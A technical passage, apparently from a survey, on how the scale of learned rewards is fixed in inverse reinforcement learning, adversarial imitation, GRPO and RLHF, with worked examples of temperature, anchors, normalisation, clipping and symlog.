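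The same paper offers a simpler "projection" version, in which w is the expert's feature expectations (the expected discounted total of each feature) minus those of a running blend of the policies found so far. The length of w is the distance between the two, so the reward shrinks as the algorithm converges. At a distance of 0.01, the reward is 100 times smaller than a unit-norm reward in the same direction. Abbeel and Ng solved each MDP exactly in their experiments, so the size of w could not affect their policies. An agent with a fixed entropy bonus, however, would tend to become more random as the algorithm converged.

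With unit-norm weights, the reward scale also depends on the choice of features. Suppose speed is the only feature that matters and has a weight of 1. If we add an exact copy of the speed feature, the two weights become 0.71 each, and the reward per unit of speed rises from 1 to 1.41.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) fixed the margin and minimised the size of the reward weights. The demonstrated path must score higher than every alternative by at least the alternative's loss, which might be the number of map cells on it that the teacher did not visit. A reward of zero does not meet this requirement. Because real demonstrations are rarely consistent, the method allows violations but penalises them. In their route-planning experiments, they penalised the square of each violation. With this penalty, doubling the loss exactly doubles the learned reward.

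The reward therefore has the same unit as the loss, which makes its size easy to interpret. If there are no violations, a path through ten wrong cells scores at least 10 lower than the teacher's path. But the designer chose the loss, so the scale reflects how much the designer minds a wrong cell, not how much the teacher does.

The three procedures can give w the same direction but very different lengths. Suppose the only alternative policy has a loss of 1, and its feature expectations differ from the expert's by a vector of length 0.1. Then w has length 1 under the unit norm, 0.1 under projection and 10 under the fixed margin.

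### A prior and an assumed level of noise

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), compute a probability distribution over rewards by updating a prior with the softmax model of the expert. They write 1/α as a single parameter for their confidence in the expert's ability to choose good actions. The prior may be uniform between −Rmax and Rmax. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior with spread σ.

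The softmax model depends only on R/α, and the Gaussian prior only on R/σ. Multiplying both α and σ by 10 therefore multiplies every inferred reward by 10 and changes nothing else. The important assumption is the ratio σ/α, which sets how large the rewards are likely to be compared with the expert's noise.

How much the prior matters depends on whether the expert ever errs. The table gives the posterior mean of the reward gap between A and B after the expert makes ten choices between them, with α = 1. Each prior on the gap is uniform from minus the bound to plus the bound.

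| Expert's choices | Bound of 10 | Bound of 20 | Bound of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten times | 6.3 | 11.4 | 51.4 |
| A nine times, B once | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the data contain no mistakes, the posterior mean of the scale is roughly half the upper bound the analyst chose for the prior, but a single mistake makes that bound almost irrelevant. A prior at least makes the assumption explicit, and the spread of the posterior shows how little the data constrain the scale, though this information is lost if the analyst passes on only the mean.

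Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampling algorithm converges quickly if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They argue that this is not a real restriction, because multiplying the rewards afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is true, but the small bound also means that each observed choice carries very little information about the reward. With Rmax = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, for example, action values differ by at most 0.2, so the model can never make one action more than 1.22 times as likely as another. Reducing α in proportion to Rmax would restore the information but break a condition of the proof.

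### A temperature of 1

Maximum-entropy IRL usually sets the temperature α to 1. The econirl documentation page *IRL Identification Boundaries* gives the gradient for the reward weights as the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. If the weights are too small, the model's policy is too random and collects too little of the features that the expert seeks. The gradient then raises the weights until the expectations match. This fixes the reward's scale in units of the expert's temperature.

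An example shows how far this can differ from the other conventions. Suppose a driver chooses between routes A and B, and takes A 90% of the time. Route A scores 0.3 higher on speed and 0.4 higher on comfort, so the difference between their feature vectors has length 0.5.

If Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a policy that always takes B, its first weights are (0.6, 0.8), the feature difference scaled to length 1. The reward gap is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. Maximum-entropy IRL with α = 1 needs a gap of ln 9 = 2.20 to reproduce the 90%, and the shortest weights that give this gap are (2.64, 3.52). These point in the same direction as Abbeel and Ng's weights but make the reward 4.4 times larger for the same features.

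The table adds maximum-margin planning with a loss of 1 for choosing the wrong route and a negligible penalty on the weights. It also shows drivers who take route A 60% or 99% of the time.

| Convention | Weights, 90% driver | Gap, 60% driver | Gap, 90% driver | Gap, 99% driver | 90% driver's agent takes A when trained at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-norm weights | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62% |
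| Margin of 1, violations penalised linearly | (1.20, 1.60) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Margin of 1, violations penalised by their square | (0.96, 1.28) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 69% |
| Unit temperature | (2.64, 3.52) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 90% |

Only the unit temperature reproduces the driver's behaviour. Another drawback of the unit norm is that its gap depends on the units of the features. If both features doubled, this gap would rise from 0.50 to 1.00. Under the other three conventions, the weights would halve and the gap would stay the same.

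If a driver always takes A, the unit-temperature gap grows without limit unless something else bounds it. The other conventions do better here, with the unit norm still giving a gap of 0.50 and the fixed margin a gap of 1.00. A unit temperature also treats every driver as equally noisy, so a distracted driver appears to have weak preferences.

### Rewards from a discriminator

Adversarial imitation trains two networks, an agent and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for pairs that look like the expert's. Several formulas can convert D into a reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks.

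The range of each formula follows from the discriminator's log-odds, h = log D − log(1 − D), which can take any value. The first formula below equals log(1 + eʰ), which is always positive, and the second equals −log(1 + e⁻ʰ), which is always negative. The third is h itself. The fourth, −h eʰ, has a maximum of 1/e, at h = −1.

| Reward | Range | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
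| −log(1 − D), from the original method, GAIL | Above 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| log D | Below 0 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| log D − log(1 − D), from adversarial IRL (AIRL) | Unlimited | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| −h eʰ, from FAIRL | Up to 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | −455 |

FAIRL performed much worse than the other three reward functions in Orsini and colleagues' first round of experiments. Clipping large rewards helped FAIRL significantly but did little for the others, so Orsini and colleagues suspect that FAIRL's exponential term produces rewards with harmfully large magnitudes. The numbers in the last row fit that explanation.

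The sign of the reward matters when episodes can end early. The GAIL reward is 0.69 per step even when the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. The log D reward is −0.69 per step in the same situation, so the agent gains by ending it. In five of the ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. On these tasks the GAIL reward did much better than the others until Orsini and colleagues added an explicit absorbing state, which encourages episodes as long as the expert's. The advantage then disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from the sign of the reward. With the absorbing state, the AIRL formula did best on demonstrations from trained agents, and the GAIL formula did best on human ones.

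These rewards have a natural unit because, according to econirl, a perfect discriminator's log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the agent's for each pair. An AIRL reward of 2.20 therefore means that a pair is nine times as common in the expert's data as in the agent's.

That unit depends on the agent as well as the expert, so the gaps between rewards shrink as the agent improves. For the driver who takes A 90% of the time, the AIRL gap between A and B is 2.20 when the agent takes A half the time, 0.81 when it takes A 80% of the time, and 0 when it matches the driver. The corresponding GAIL gaps are 0.85, 0.35 and 0. This is useful for imitation, because the rewards no longer favour any change once the agent matches the expert. It is a serious problem for retraining from scratch, because a discriminator saved at the end of successful training gives nearly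 the same reward to everything, and multiplying the remaining differences would mostly amplify noise.

Regularising the discriminator also affects the reward's size. Weight decay, for instance, limits the size of the log-odds and therefore of the AIRL reward. Orsini and colleagues found that explicit regularisation mattered only on the more complicated tasks. However, they judged it by the agent's performance during imitation, which does not show whether the saved reward had a sensible scale.

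### Why adversarial IRL implies a temperature of 1

The original AIRL method avoids the vanishing reward by building the agent's policy into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here f is a learned function and π is the current policy. The denominators cancel in the reward, which leaves

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π over the policy's own actions is its entropy. An agent that maximises this reward therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus with weight α = 1.

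When the agent matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. For the driver, f is log 0.9 for A and log 0.1 for B, a gap of 2.20 that remains after the agent has learned to imitate. The function to save is therefore f, with a temperature of 1. econirl notes that f is the soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and that extracting a reward from it requires further conditions, including deterministic transitions and rewards that depend only on the state. These conditions concern shaping and do not change the temperature.

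A programmer can easily count the entropy twice. If the agent's algorithm adds its own entropy bonus with a weight of 1, the total temperature is 2, so the driver's odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 and the agent takes A only 75% of the time. Orsini and colleagues found that including log π in the discriminator significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic. They point out that soft actor-critic learns from old data. The algorithm's entropy bonus may also have contributed, but they did not test that.

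Many implementations use the AIRL reward formula with an ordinary discriminator that leaves out log π. The resulting reward has no implied temperature, and differences in reward vanish at convergence, as they do in GAIL.

### Coherent rewards

Watson, Huang and Heess, in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), dispense with the discriminator. They first train a policy q to copy the expert's actions, then define the reward as

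R(s, a) = α [log q(a | s) − log p(a | s)]

where p is a prior policy, such as a uniform one. They call this reward coherent because q is already the optimal policy for it at temperature α, with the penalty taken relative to p. Ideally it is positive for the expert's actions, negative for other actions in states that the expert visited, and zero in unfamiliar states, where q should fall back to p.

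With two actions, a uniform prior and the 90% driver, the reward is 0.59α for A and −1.61α for B. Since q cannot exceed 1, a uniform prior over k actions limits the reward to α log k, but there is no lower limit. With continuous actions there is no upper limit either, because a narrow distribution can have an arbitrarily high density. Suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 and the copied policy is Gaussian. Its most likely action has a reward of 2.1α if the standard deviation is 0.1 and 4.4α if it is 0.01. Over eight independent action dimensions, these rewards become 17α and 35α. The minimum standard deviation that a programmer allows therefore helps set the reward scale.

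Training on this reward at temperature α returns q, so Watson and colleagues improve the policy at a lower temperature. Only the ratio of the training temperature to α affects the result, so α only sets the reward's unit. They recommend equal temperatures if the demonstrations cover the task well and a lower training temperature otherwise.

The method's main advantage is that it gives the temperature along with the reward. Its weakness is that the reward depends on q even in states where q has no data. Watson and colleagues show that ordinary policy networks do not return to the prior in unfamiliar states and typically favour extreme actions there, so they had to design networks that do. Without that change, the rewards in unfamiliar states could be large and meaningless.

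With a uniform prior and α = 1, the coherent reward differs from AIRL's f only by the constant log k, which can still matter when episodes end early. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so f penalises every step, while the coherent reward averages zero or more under the copied policy.

### Penalties on implicit rewards

Another family of methods trains only a Q network and computes the reward from it as R = Q(s, a) − γV(s'). *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) describes two earlier examples, IQ-Learn and LS-IQ, and introduces a third. In all three, a squared penalty keeps the reward from growing.

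IQ-Learn raises the reward on the expert's data, lowers it on the agent's, and subtracts ω times the average squared reward on each. (The papers call this coefficient c.) Consider a state-action pair with a frequency of e in the expert's data and p in the agent's. Its reward contributes

(e − p)R − ω(e + p)R²

to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

R = (e − p) / (2ω(e + p))

The fraction (e − p)/(e + p) lies between −1 and 1, so the absolute value of the reward is at most 1/(2ω). The reward reaches this limit only for pairs that appear in one data set and never in the other.

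This protects against the runaway rewards that an error-free expert can cause, but it also makes the agent more random than a noisy expert. For the 90% driver, with an entropy weight of α = 1, the reward and the policy are consistent with each other at these values:

| Penalty coefficient ω | Largest possible reward | Gap between A and B | Agent takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 67% |
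| 0.1 | 5 | 1.56 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.11 | 89% |
| No penalty | Unlimited | 2.20 | 90% |

Multiplying α by some number and dividing ω by the same number rescales the reward without changing the policy, so the distortion depends on the product αω. At α = 0.05 and ω = 0.1, the agent takes A 90% of the time, to the nearest percentage point. According to econirl, shaping does not change the rest of the IQ-Learn objective, so in longer tasks the penalty also determines which of the equivalent shaped rewards the method returns.

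LS-IQ pulls the reward towards +1 on expert data and −1 on the agent's data. Minimising the squared distance from those targets gives R = (e − p)/(e + p), which is the IQ-Learn formula with ω = 0.5. Karimi and Ebadzadeh criticise such fixed targets for treating all tasks and all state-action pairs alike.

#### RIZE and its ablations

RIZE replaces the fixed targets with two that move during training. One follows the average reward on expert data and the other follows the average on the agent's data. Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that the reward which minimises the penalty lies between the targets. The full objective also pushes the two averages apart, however, and including that term gives

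R = (e T_E + p T_A)/(e + p) + (e − p)/(2ω(e + p))

where T_E and T_A are the expert and agent targets. The reward can therefore lie outside the targets by up to 1/(2ω). Training starts with T_E = 10 and T_A = 5. With ω = 0.1, the setting for three of the four simulated robots, the initial range is 0 to 15. With ω = 0.5, the setting for the humanoid, it is 4 to 11.

The formula does not tie the rewards to a particular level. Once the agent matches the expert, any constant reward is stable as long as both targets equal it. Each target moves from its starting value towards the average reward on its own data, at a speed set by its learning rate. The targets' starting values and learning rates therefore help determine the final scale.

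The ablations are consistent with this. Karimi and Ebadzadeh ran them on Ant, a four-legged robot, with three demonstrations and five runs per setting:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Moving target for expert data only, for agent data only, or for neither | Using both worked best. Expert only beat agent only, but neither reached expert level consistently, and both got worse over time. |
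| ω raised from 0.1 to 0.6 | The larger penalty constrained the rewards too much and limited learning. |
| α raised from 0.05 to 0.5 | Training became less stable, and the policy could collapse. |
| Starting values of the targets | The expert target tolerated different values. A poor start for the agent target hurt learning. |
| Learning rates of the targets | The agent target had to move very slowly. The expert target tolerated faster changes. |

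Raising α tenfold while keeping ω and the starting targets fixed divides the initial reward-to-temperature ratio by ten, so the third row is in effect a test of reward scale. Adaptive targets remove the need to choose ±1, but they introduce two starting values and two learning rates.

RIZE was the only method tested to reach expert level on the humanoid, and it did so with three demonstrations. It also differs from its competitors in learning a whole distribution of returns instead of an average, which may explain the result. Another possible reason is that its rewards start out positive, which favours longer episodes, and a humanoid's episode ends when it falls. The experiments did not separate these explanations. With ten demonstrations, expert and agent rewards settle at similar values in most tasks, so a saved RIZE reward may share the discriminator's problem of a vanishing gap between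 the two.

### Anchors

Economists and some IRL researchers make the reward unique by fixing part of it in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* puts the common conventions into one formula. For every state,

Σ_a μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s)

where μ is a reference policy and g is a known function. If μ always takes the same action, the formula fixes that action's reward, as in the bus-engine model. The action may be an outside option, such as doing nothing. A uniform μ with g = 0 makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. In medicine, μ could be standard care, with g estimated from patients' recorded outcomes.

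These conventions remove the freedom for shaping but leave the scale open. The driver's choices give a gap of 2.20α whichever anchor the analyst uses:

| Anchor | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| B is worth 0 | 2.20α | 0 |
| Rewards sum to 0 | 1.10α | −1.10α |
| The driver's average reward is 0 | 0.22α | −1.98α |
| B is worth 5 | 5 + 2.20α | 5 |

The paper sets α = 1 and absorbs the true temperature into the reward. It also proves that comparing policies in the original environment requires no anchor, because log π alone gives the correct differences in value there, in units of the temperature.

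Anchors matter when the reward is reused in an environment with different transitions or a different discount, because shaping can change the optimal policy there. A zero anchor helps in this case because it makes the whole reward proportional to the assumed temperature, so an error in that temperature cancels if the new policy is trained at the same value. In the last row of the table, however, the 5 may be in dollars while 2.20α is in units of an assumed temperature, so changing α alters the ratio between the two rewards.

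In tasks with many steps, the formula for the anchored reward shows what goes wrong. If the analyst assumes a temperature of 1 and the true one is α, the learned reward, compared with the true reward divided by α, contains the extra term

(1 − 1/α)(V_g(s) − γE[V_g(s')])

where V_g is the value of the reference policy when g is the reward. This is shaping for the original environment. After a change of transitions or discount it can favour the wrong actions, unless g is the same in every state. A realistic nonzero anchor therefore makes the assumed temperature more important.

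Two papers from 2026 apply anchors to this kind of transfer. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer separate rewards for many agents at once, for example to predict how commuters would re-route if a train line closed. They assume an entropy weight of 1 for every agent. With a zero anchor, this assumption is harmless when predicting each commuter's new route, provided the commuter's choices stay as noisy as before. But it would bias a decision about which line to close based on the commuters' total losses, because the most consistent commuters would appear to have the most at stake.

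*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explicitly measures rewards in units of the original expert's temperature and defines the temperature in the new environment relative to that. A new temperature of 0.5 therefore specifies an agent half as noisy as the expert. With a zero anchor, nobody has to know how noisy the expert was in absolute terms.

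## Rescaling a learned reward before and during training

Practitioners can rescale a learned reward before training a policy on it, and many training programs do so automatically. Dividing only the learned reward by 5 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the temperature α or the KL coefficient β by 5. If the entropy bonus or KL penalty is also divided by 5, its ratio to the reward is unchanged, so the best policy stays the same and only the learning process changes.

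### A standard deviation measured once

The simplest procedure needs a frozen reward function r and a fixed set of data:

1. Score every item in the data with r.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores.
3. Train on r/σ, or on (r − μ)/σ.
4. Store μ and σ with the reward, so that others can undo the change.

*Dream2Reward* (2026), which learns rewards for robot manipulation from successful demonstrations, standardises each reward with fixed per-task statistics. This puts competing reward models on comparable scales, and the reward function stays the same throughout training.

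Subtracting μ is a shift, so dividing by σ alone is safer if episodes can end early.

The rescaled reward depends on which data are used to compute σ. The driver from the previous section takes route A 90% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 2.20 between A and B at α = 1. If the data contain A and B equally often, σ is half the gap, so dividing by σ makes the gap 2. If σ is computed from the driver's own choices, it is 0.3 times the gap, and the gap becomes 3.33. An agent trained at α = 1 then takes A 88% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second.

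The original gap of 2.20 does not affect either result. A driver who takes A only 60% of the time has a gap of 0.41, and on balanced data that also becomes 2. Standardising therefore discards the information about the strength of the preference that could be inferred from the expert's mistakes. If the reward came with a temperature, dividing it by σ as well keeps this information.

### Running statistics

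A program can also keep updating σ from the data that the agent collects. For tasks with many steps, it usually tracks a discounted running total of the rewards, which it resets to zero at the start of each episode:

G ← γG + r

r' = r / √(Var(G) + κ)

Here Var(G) is the running variance of G, and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scaling uses the variance of G rather than of single rewards because the value network has to predict returns. Suppose γ = 0.99 and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the return is about 7 if rewards at different steps are independent, but 100 if every step of an endless episode has the same reward. Dividing by the standard deviation of single rewards would not remove this difference.

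*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) applies this method to a curiosity bonus, because the size of the bonus varies between environments and over the course of training. A learned reward that is still changing has the same problem. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) instead uses the spread of single rewards. It keeps a moving average m₁ of the rewards and m₂ of their squares, with a weight of 0.99 on the past and 0.01 on the newest batch. After a correction for starting both averages at zero, it divides by

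σ = √(max(m₂ − m₁², 0) + 10⁻⁸)

The constant keeps σ from falling below 0.0001, so this formula can still enlarge a reward 10,000 times.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a safeguard for SimbaV2, a network architecture that they use with soft actor-critic. Its value network can represent returns only up to a limit, G_max, so they divide each reward by

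max(√(Var(G) + κ), G_seen/G_max)

where G_seen is the largest running total so far. Without the second term, an agent that performs consistently well has returns with little variance, and dividing by their standard deviation pushes them past the limit. To avoid a shift, Lee and colleagues do not subtract a mean.

Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation changes the objective during training. If the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5 as the agent improves, a fixed temperature of 0.1 ends up having the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 on the raw rewards. Programs that learn from stored experience should store the raw rewards and divide them when sampling a batch, so that all the rewards in the batch are on the same scale.

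In adversarial imitation, the running standard deviation σ shrinks along with the gaps between rewards, so dividing by σ keeps scaling the rewards back up to the same size, even when the remaining gaps are mostly noise.

### Clipping, PopArt, percentiles and symlog

Clipping replaces any reward above k with k and any reward below −k with −k. It limits the damage from extreme rewards but can change the ranking of policies. With k = 5, a single reward of 18 becomes 5, so it counts for less than two rewards of 3.

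PopArt leaves the reward alone and normalises the targets of the value network. The network's output n(s) predicts (G − μ)/σ, where G is now the return from state s, and the program recovers the value as V(s) = σn(s) + μ. When the statistics change to μ' and σ', the program adjusts the weights w and bias b of the last layer:

w ← (σ/σ')w

b ← (σb + μ − μ')/σ'

These changes cancel the change in the statistics, so V(s) stays the same. PopArt therefore does not alter the objective. But the policy's updates still grow with the reward unless the program also divides the advantages by σ.

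Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, designed DreamerV3 to learn more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. The algorithm learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined experience. To set the size of policy updates, it measures the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns in each batch:

S ← 0.99S + 0.01 × (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

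advantage' = advantage / max(1, S)

DreamerV3 divides returns by max(1, S), where S is a running average of the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, and then adds an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.0003. Percentiles make S less sensitive to outliers than the smallest and largest returns would. Because of the lower limit of 1, the algorithm shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones. Hafner and colleagues introduced this scaling because standard deviations are close to zero when rewards are rare, and dividing by them greatly amplifies any signal.

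That limit is less suitable for a learned reward in arbitrary units. If the returns span 0.01, DreamerV3 leaves them unchanged, and the entropy bonus has 100 times the relative weight it would have if they spanned 1. Rescaling such a reward to a reasonable size before training would be sensible.

For predictions of rewards and returns, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

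The network learns to predict the compressed target, and the inverse function converts its output back to the original scale. With squared error, this underestimates uncertain returns. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 99, the compressed targets are 0 and 4.61. The network learns their mean, 2.30, which converts back to 9, although the true mean is 49.5. For uncertain targets, Hafner and colleagues instead have the network assign probabilities to a set of exponentially spaced values. The prediction is the probability-weighted average of those values, which can recover the true mean.

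### One list of rewards, seven procedures

The table shows how several procedures transform five example reward-model scores of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 18. The last column shows the result for the 18 if every raw reward is 100 times smaller and the stored settings stay the same. The percentile scaling and symlog rows only illustrate the formulas, because DreamerV3 does not apply either to the rewards themselves.

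| Procedure | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 | The 18, at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by a stored σ of 2 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.09 |
| Divide by the batch σ, 7.07 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Subtract the batch mean, 4, and divide by σ | −0.71 | −0.57 | −0.42 | −0.28 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Clip at ±5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.18 |
| Clip at ±5, subtract the new mean and divide by the new σ | −1.17 | −0.68 | −0.19 | 0.29 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
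| Divide by the percentile range, 15.6, or by 1 if the range is smaller | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Symlog | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 2.94 | 0.17 |

Only the rows that use the batch's own standard deviation without clipping give the same result at both scales, but they are sensitive to outliers. The score of 18 shrinks the difference between 1 and 2 to 0.14, while clipping first leaves a difference of 0.49. Clipping helps if the 18 is a reward model error, but if the 18 is correct, clipping removes most of the best output's advantage.

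### Division within a group

Language-model training often normalises rewards using statistics from the current batch. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation, because differences in reward scores can make gradients too variable. The many prompts in a batch therefore share one scale.

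Other methods use separate statistics for each prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which trains image generators, keeps a running mean and standard deviation for every prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several completions of the same prompt and uses only that group:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

GRPO computes the advantage A_i of completion i by subtracting the mean reward of all completions sampled for the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation σ, so it doesn't need a value network. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c leaves A_i unchanged. The effective reward scale for each prompt is therefore 1/σ. If the loss also contains a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β, the ratio of this scale to β is highest on prompts whose completions receive nearly equal rewards.

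Dividing by each group's own standard deviation σ can turn noise into a full-sized training signal. A pair of completions with scores of 3.00 and 3.01 receives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as a pair with scores of 1 and 5. If both pairs are in the same batch, subtracting each pair's mean and dividing by one shared standard deviation gives about ±0.004 for the first pair and ±1.41 for the second. Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows learning, and division by σ counteracts this whether the small differences are real or not.

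*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that dividing by the standard deviation biases training towards questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because their rewards vary least. It proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but omits this division. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, so comparing the full algorithm with GRPO does not isolate the effect of scaling.

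This bias is easy to calculate when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The gradient of p with respect to the log-odds of success is p(1 − p), and dividing it by the standard deviation leaves √(p(1 − p)). A question with p = 0.5 therefore gets about 25 times as large a gradient as one with p = 0.99 without the division, and about 5 times as large with it. GRPO, which divides, still gives most weight to questions of medium difficulty, but favours them less strongly than Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide.

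With large groups, and ignoring the KL penalty and clipping, GRPO's updates maximise the average of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p, where p is the success rate on a question. Both measures rise with p, but the arcsine version gives more weight to gains on questions where p is close to 0 or 1. This is a bias if the goal is the highest average success rate, though it may help sustain progress on nearly solved or nearly hopeless questions. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, recommends a compromise that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

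When all completions in a group earn the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from them. *DCPO* (2025) also defines statistics that pool all the completions generated for a prompt so far. After i rounds with equal group sizes, the pooled variance is

(1/i) × [σ_new² + (i − 1)σ_old² + ((i − 1)/i)(μ_old − μ_new)²]

Suppose half the answers were correct in the first round and all are correct in the second. The second round's standard deviation is zero. Pooling the two rounds gives a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each second-round answer gets an advantage of 0.58. However, the pooled figures include answers from older versions of the policy.

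### Several reward predictors or users

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. They normalised the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation because, they wrote, the learning problem leaves the position of the rewards undetermined. For clips of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect which clip the model predicts people will prefer.

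That argument covers the offset but not the scale, which Bradley-Terry comparisons measure in units of the judge's noise. Two features of the method still made the raw scale unreliable. In some experiments, a program that always preferred the better clip replaced the human judges, so the data put no upper limit on the rewards. The method also kept adjusting regularisation, which affects the size of the output, to hold the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Normalising the rewards to a constant standard deviation protected the policy from these changes and suited hyperparameters borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. Christiano and colleagues changed only one of these hyperparameters, the entropy bonus of one algorithm, because a changing reward requires more exploration.

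"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trains several reward predictors and normalises each one before averaging them. Otherwise the predictor with the largest outputs would dominate the average. Suppose one predictor's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 and it scores A above B by 1, while another's have a standard deviation of 10 and it scores B above A by 5. The raw average favours B by 2, but dividing each predictor's outputs by their standard deviation first gives an average that favours A by 0.25.

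A learned reward still has to be weighted against other reward terms after it is normalised. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) trains a robot using a discriminator's unbounded output as the imitation reward. The arbitrary scale of this output made it hard to add terms for stable motion, so the method normalises it first. The imitation reward still needs a weight that varies by motion.

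An offset can also matter when training combines a learned reward with another reward. *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space* (2019) adds a GAIL-style reward, which is always positive, to a reward for reaching a goal. An agent could collect the positive reward by walking around the goal without reaching it, and training without normalisation usually failed. The paper normalises the GAIL-style reward by subtracting either 0.69, its value when the discriminator is undecided, or the batch average.

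*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) learns different rewards for different users and compares ways to put them on one scale. In a maze navigation task, dividing each user's rewards by their mean over a batch of states failed badly. Dividing by the largest reward in the data set worked reasonably well, and a method that estimates normalised rewards directly did best. A mean is a poor divisor because it can be close to zero or negative. For example, rewards of −3, −1 and 1 have a mean of −1, and dividing by it gives 3, 1 and −1, which reverses the user's preferences.

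### Tests of normalisation

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) added DreamerV3's stabilising techniques to PPO and tested them on 57 Atari games and 35 simulated control tasks. The highest possible scores in the games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Programs for these games usually clip each reward to between −1 and 1.

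The techniques made little difference on Atari with clipping. Without clipping, they recovered most of the performance PPO lost, although ordinary PPO with clipping still did slightly better. Symlog had by far the largest effect. On the control tasks, where returns already lay between 0 and 1,000, each technique on its own left performance about the same or slightly worse. The ablations used three runs per setting on Atari and five on the control tasks.

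Percentile scaling in PPO also needed slower updates to the running estimate S, because returns on the control tasks could fall gradually to zero when S changed too quickly. Sullivan and colleagues therefore raised the weight on past values from 0.99 to 0.995 for control and 0.999 for Atari.

Clipping may be harder to use with learned rewards. Atari points are whole numbers, so a limit of 1 leaves the smallest rewards intact and reduces the larger ones to the same size. With a learned reward, a limit of 1 might clip every value or none.

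Lee and colleagues tested SimbaV2 with and without reward scaling, and separately without the safeguard that keeps returns below G_max. They averaged three runs of each variant. The benchmarks use different score units.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Full method | No reward scaling | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 5 | 1.617 | 1.395 | 1.620 |
| DeepMind Control, easier tasks | 21 | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.824 |
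| DeepMind Control, harder tasks | 7 | 0.729 | 0.712 | 0.733 |
| MyoSuite | 10 | 0.847 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | 0.776 | 0.735 | 0.787 |
| All | 57 | 0.892 | 0.852 | 0.868 |

Removing reward scaling lowered the overall score by 4%. About half of that loss came from the five MuJoCo tasks, where returns vary most. The 95% intervals for the overall scores overlap, so the evidence for a benefit is modest. Removing the safeguard did the most harm on the easier control tasks, where agents reach consistently high returns.

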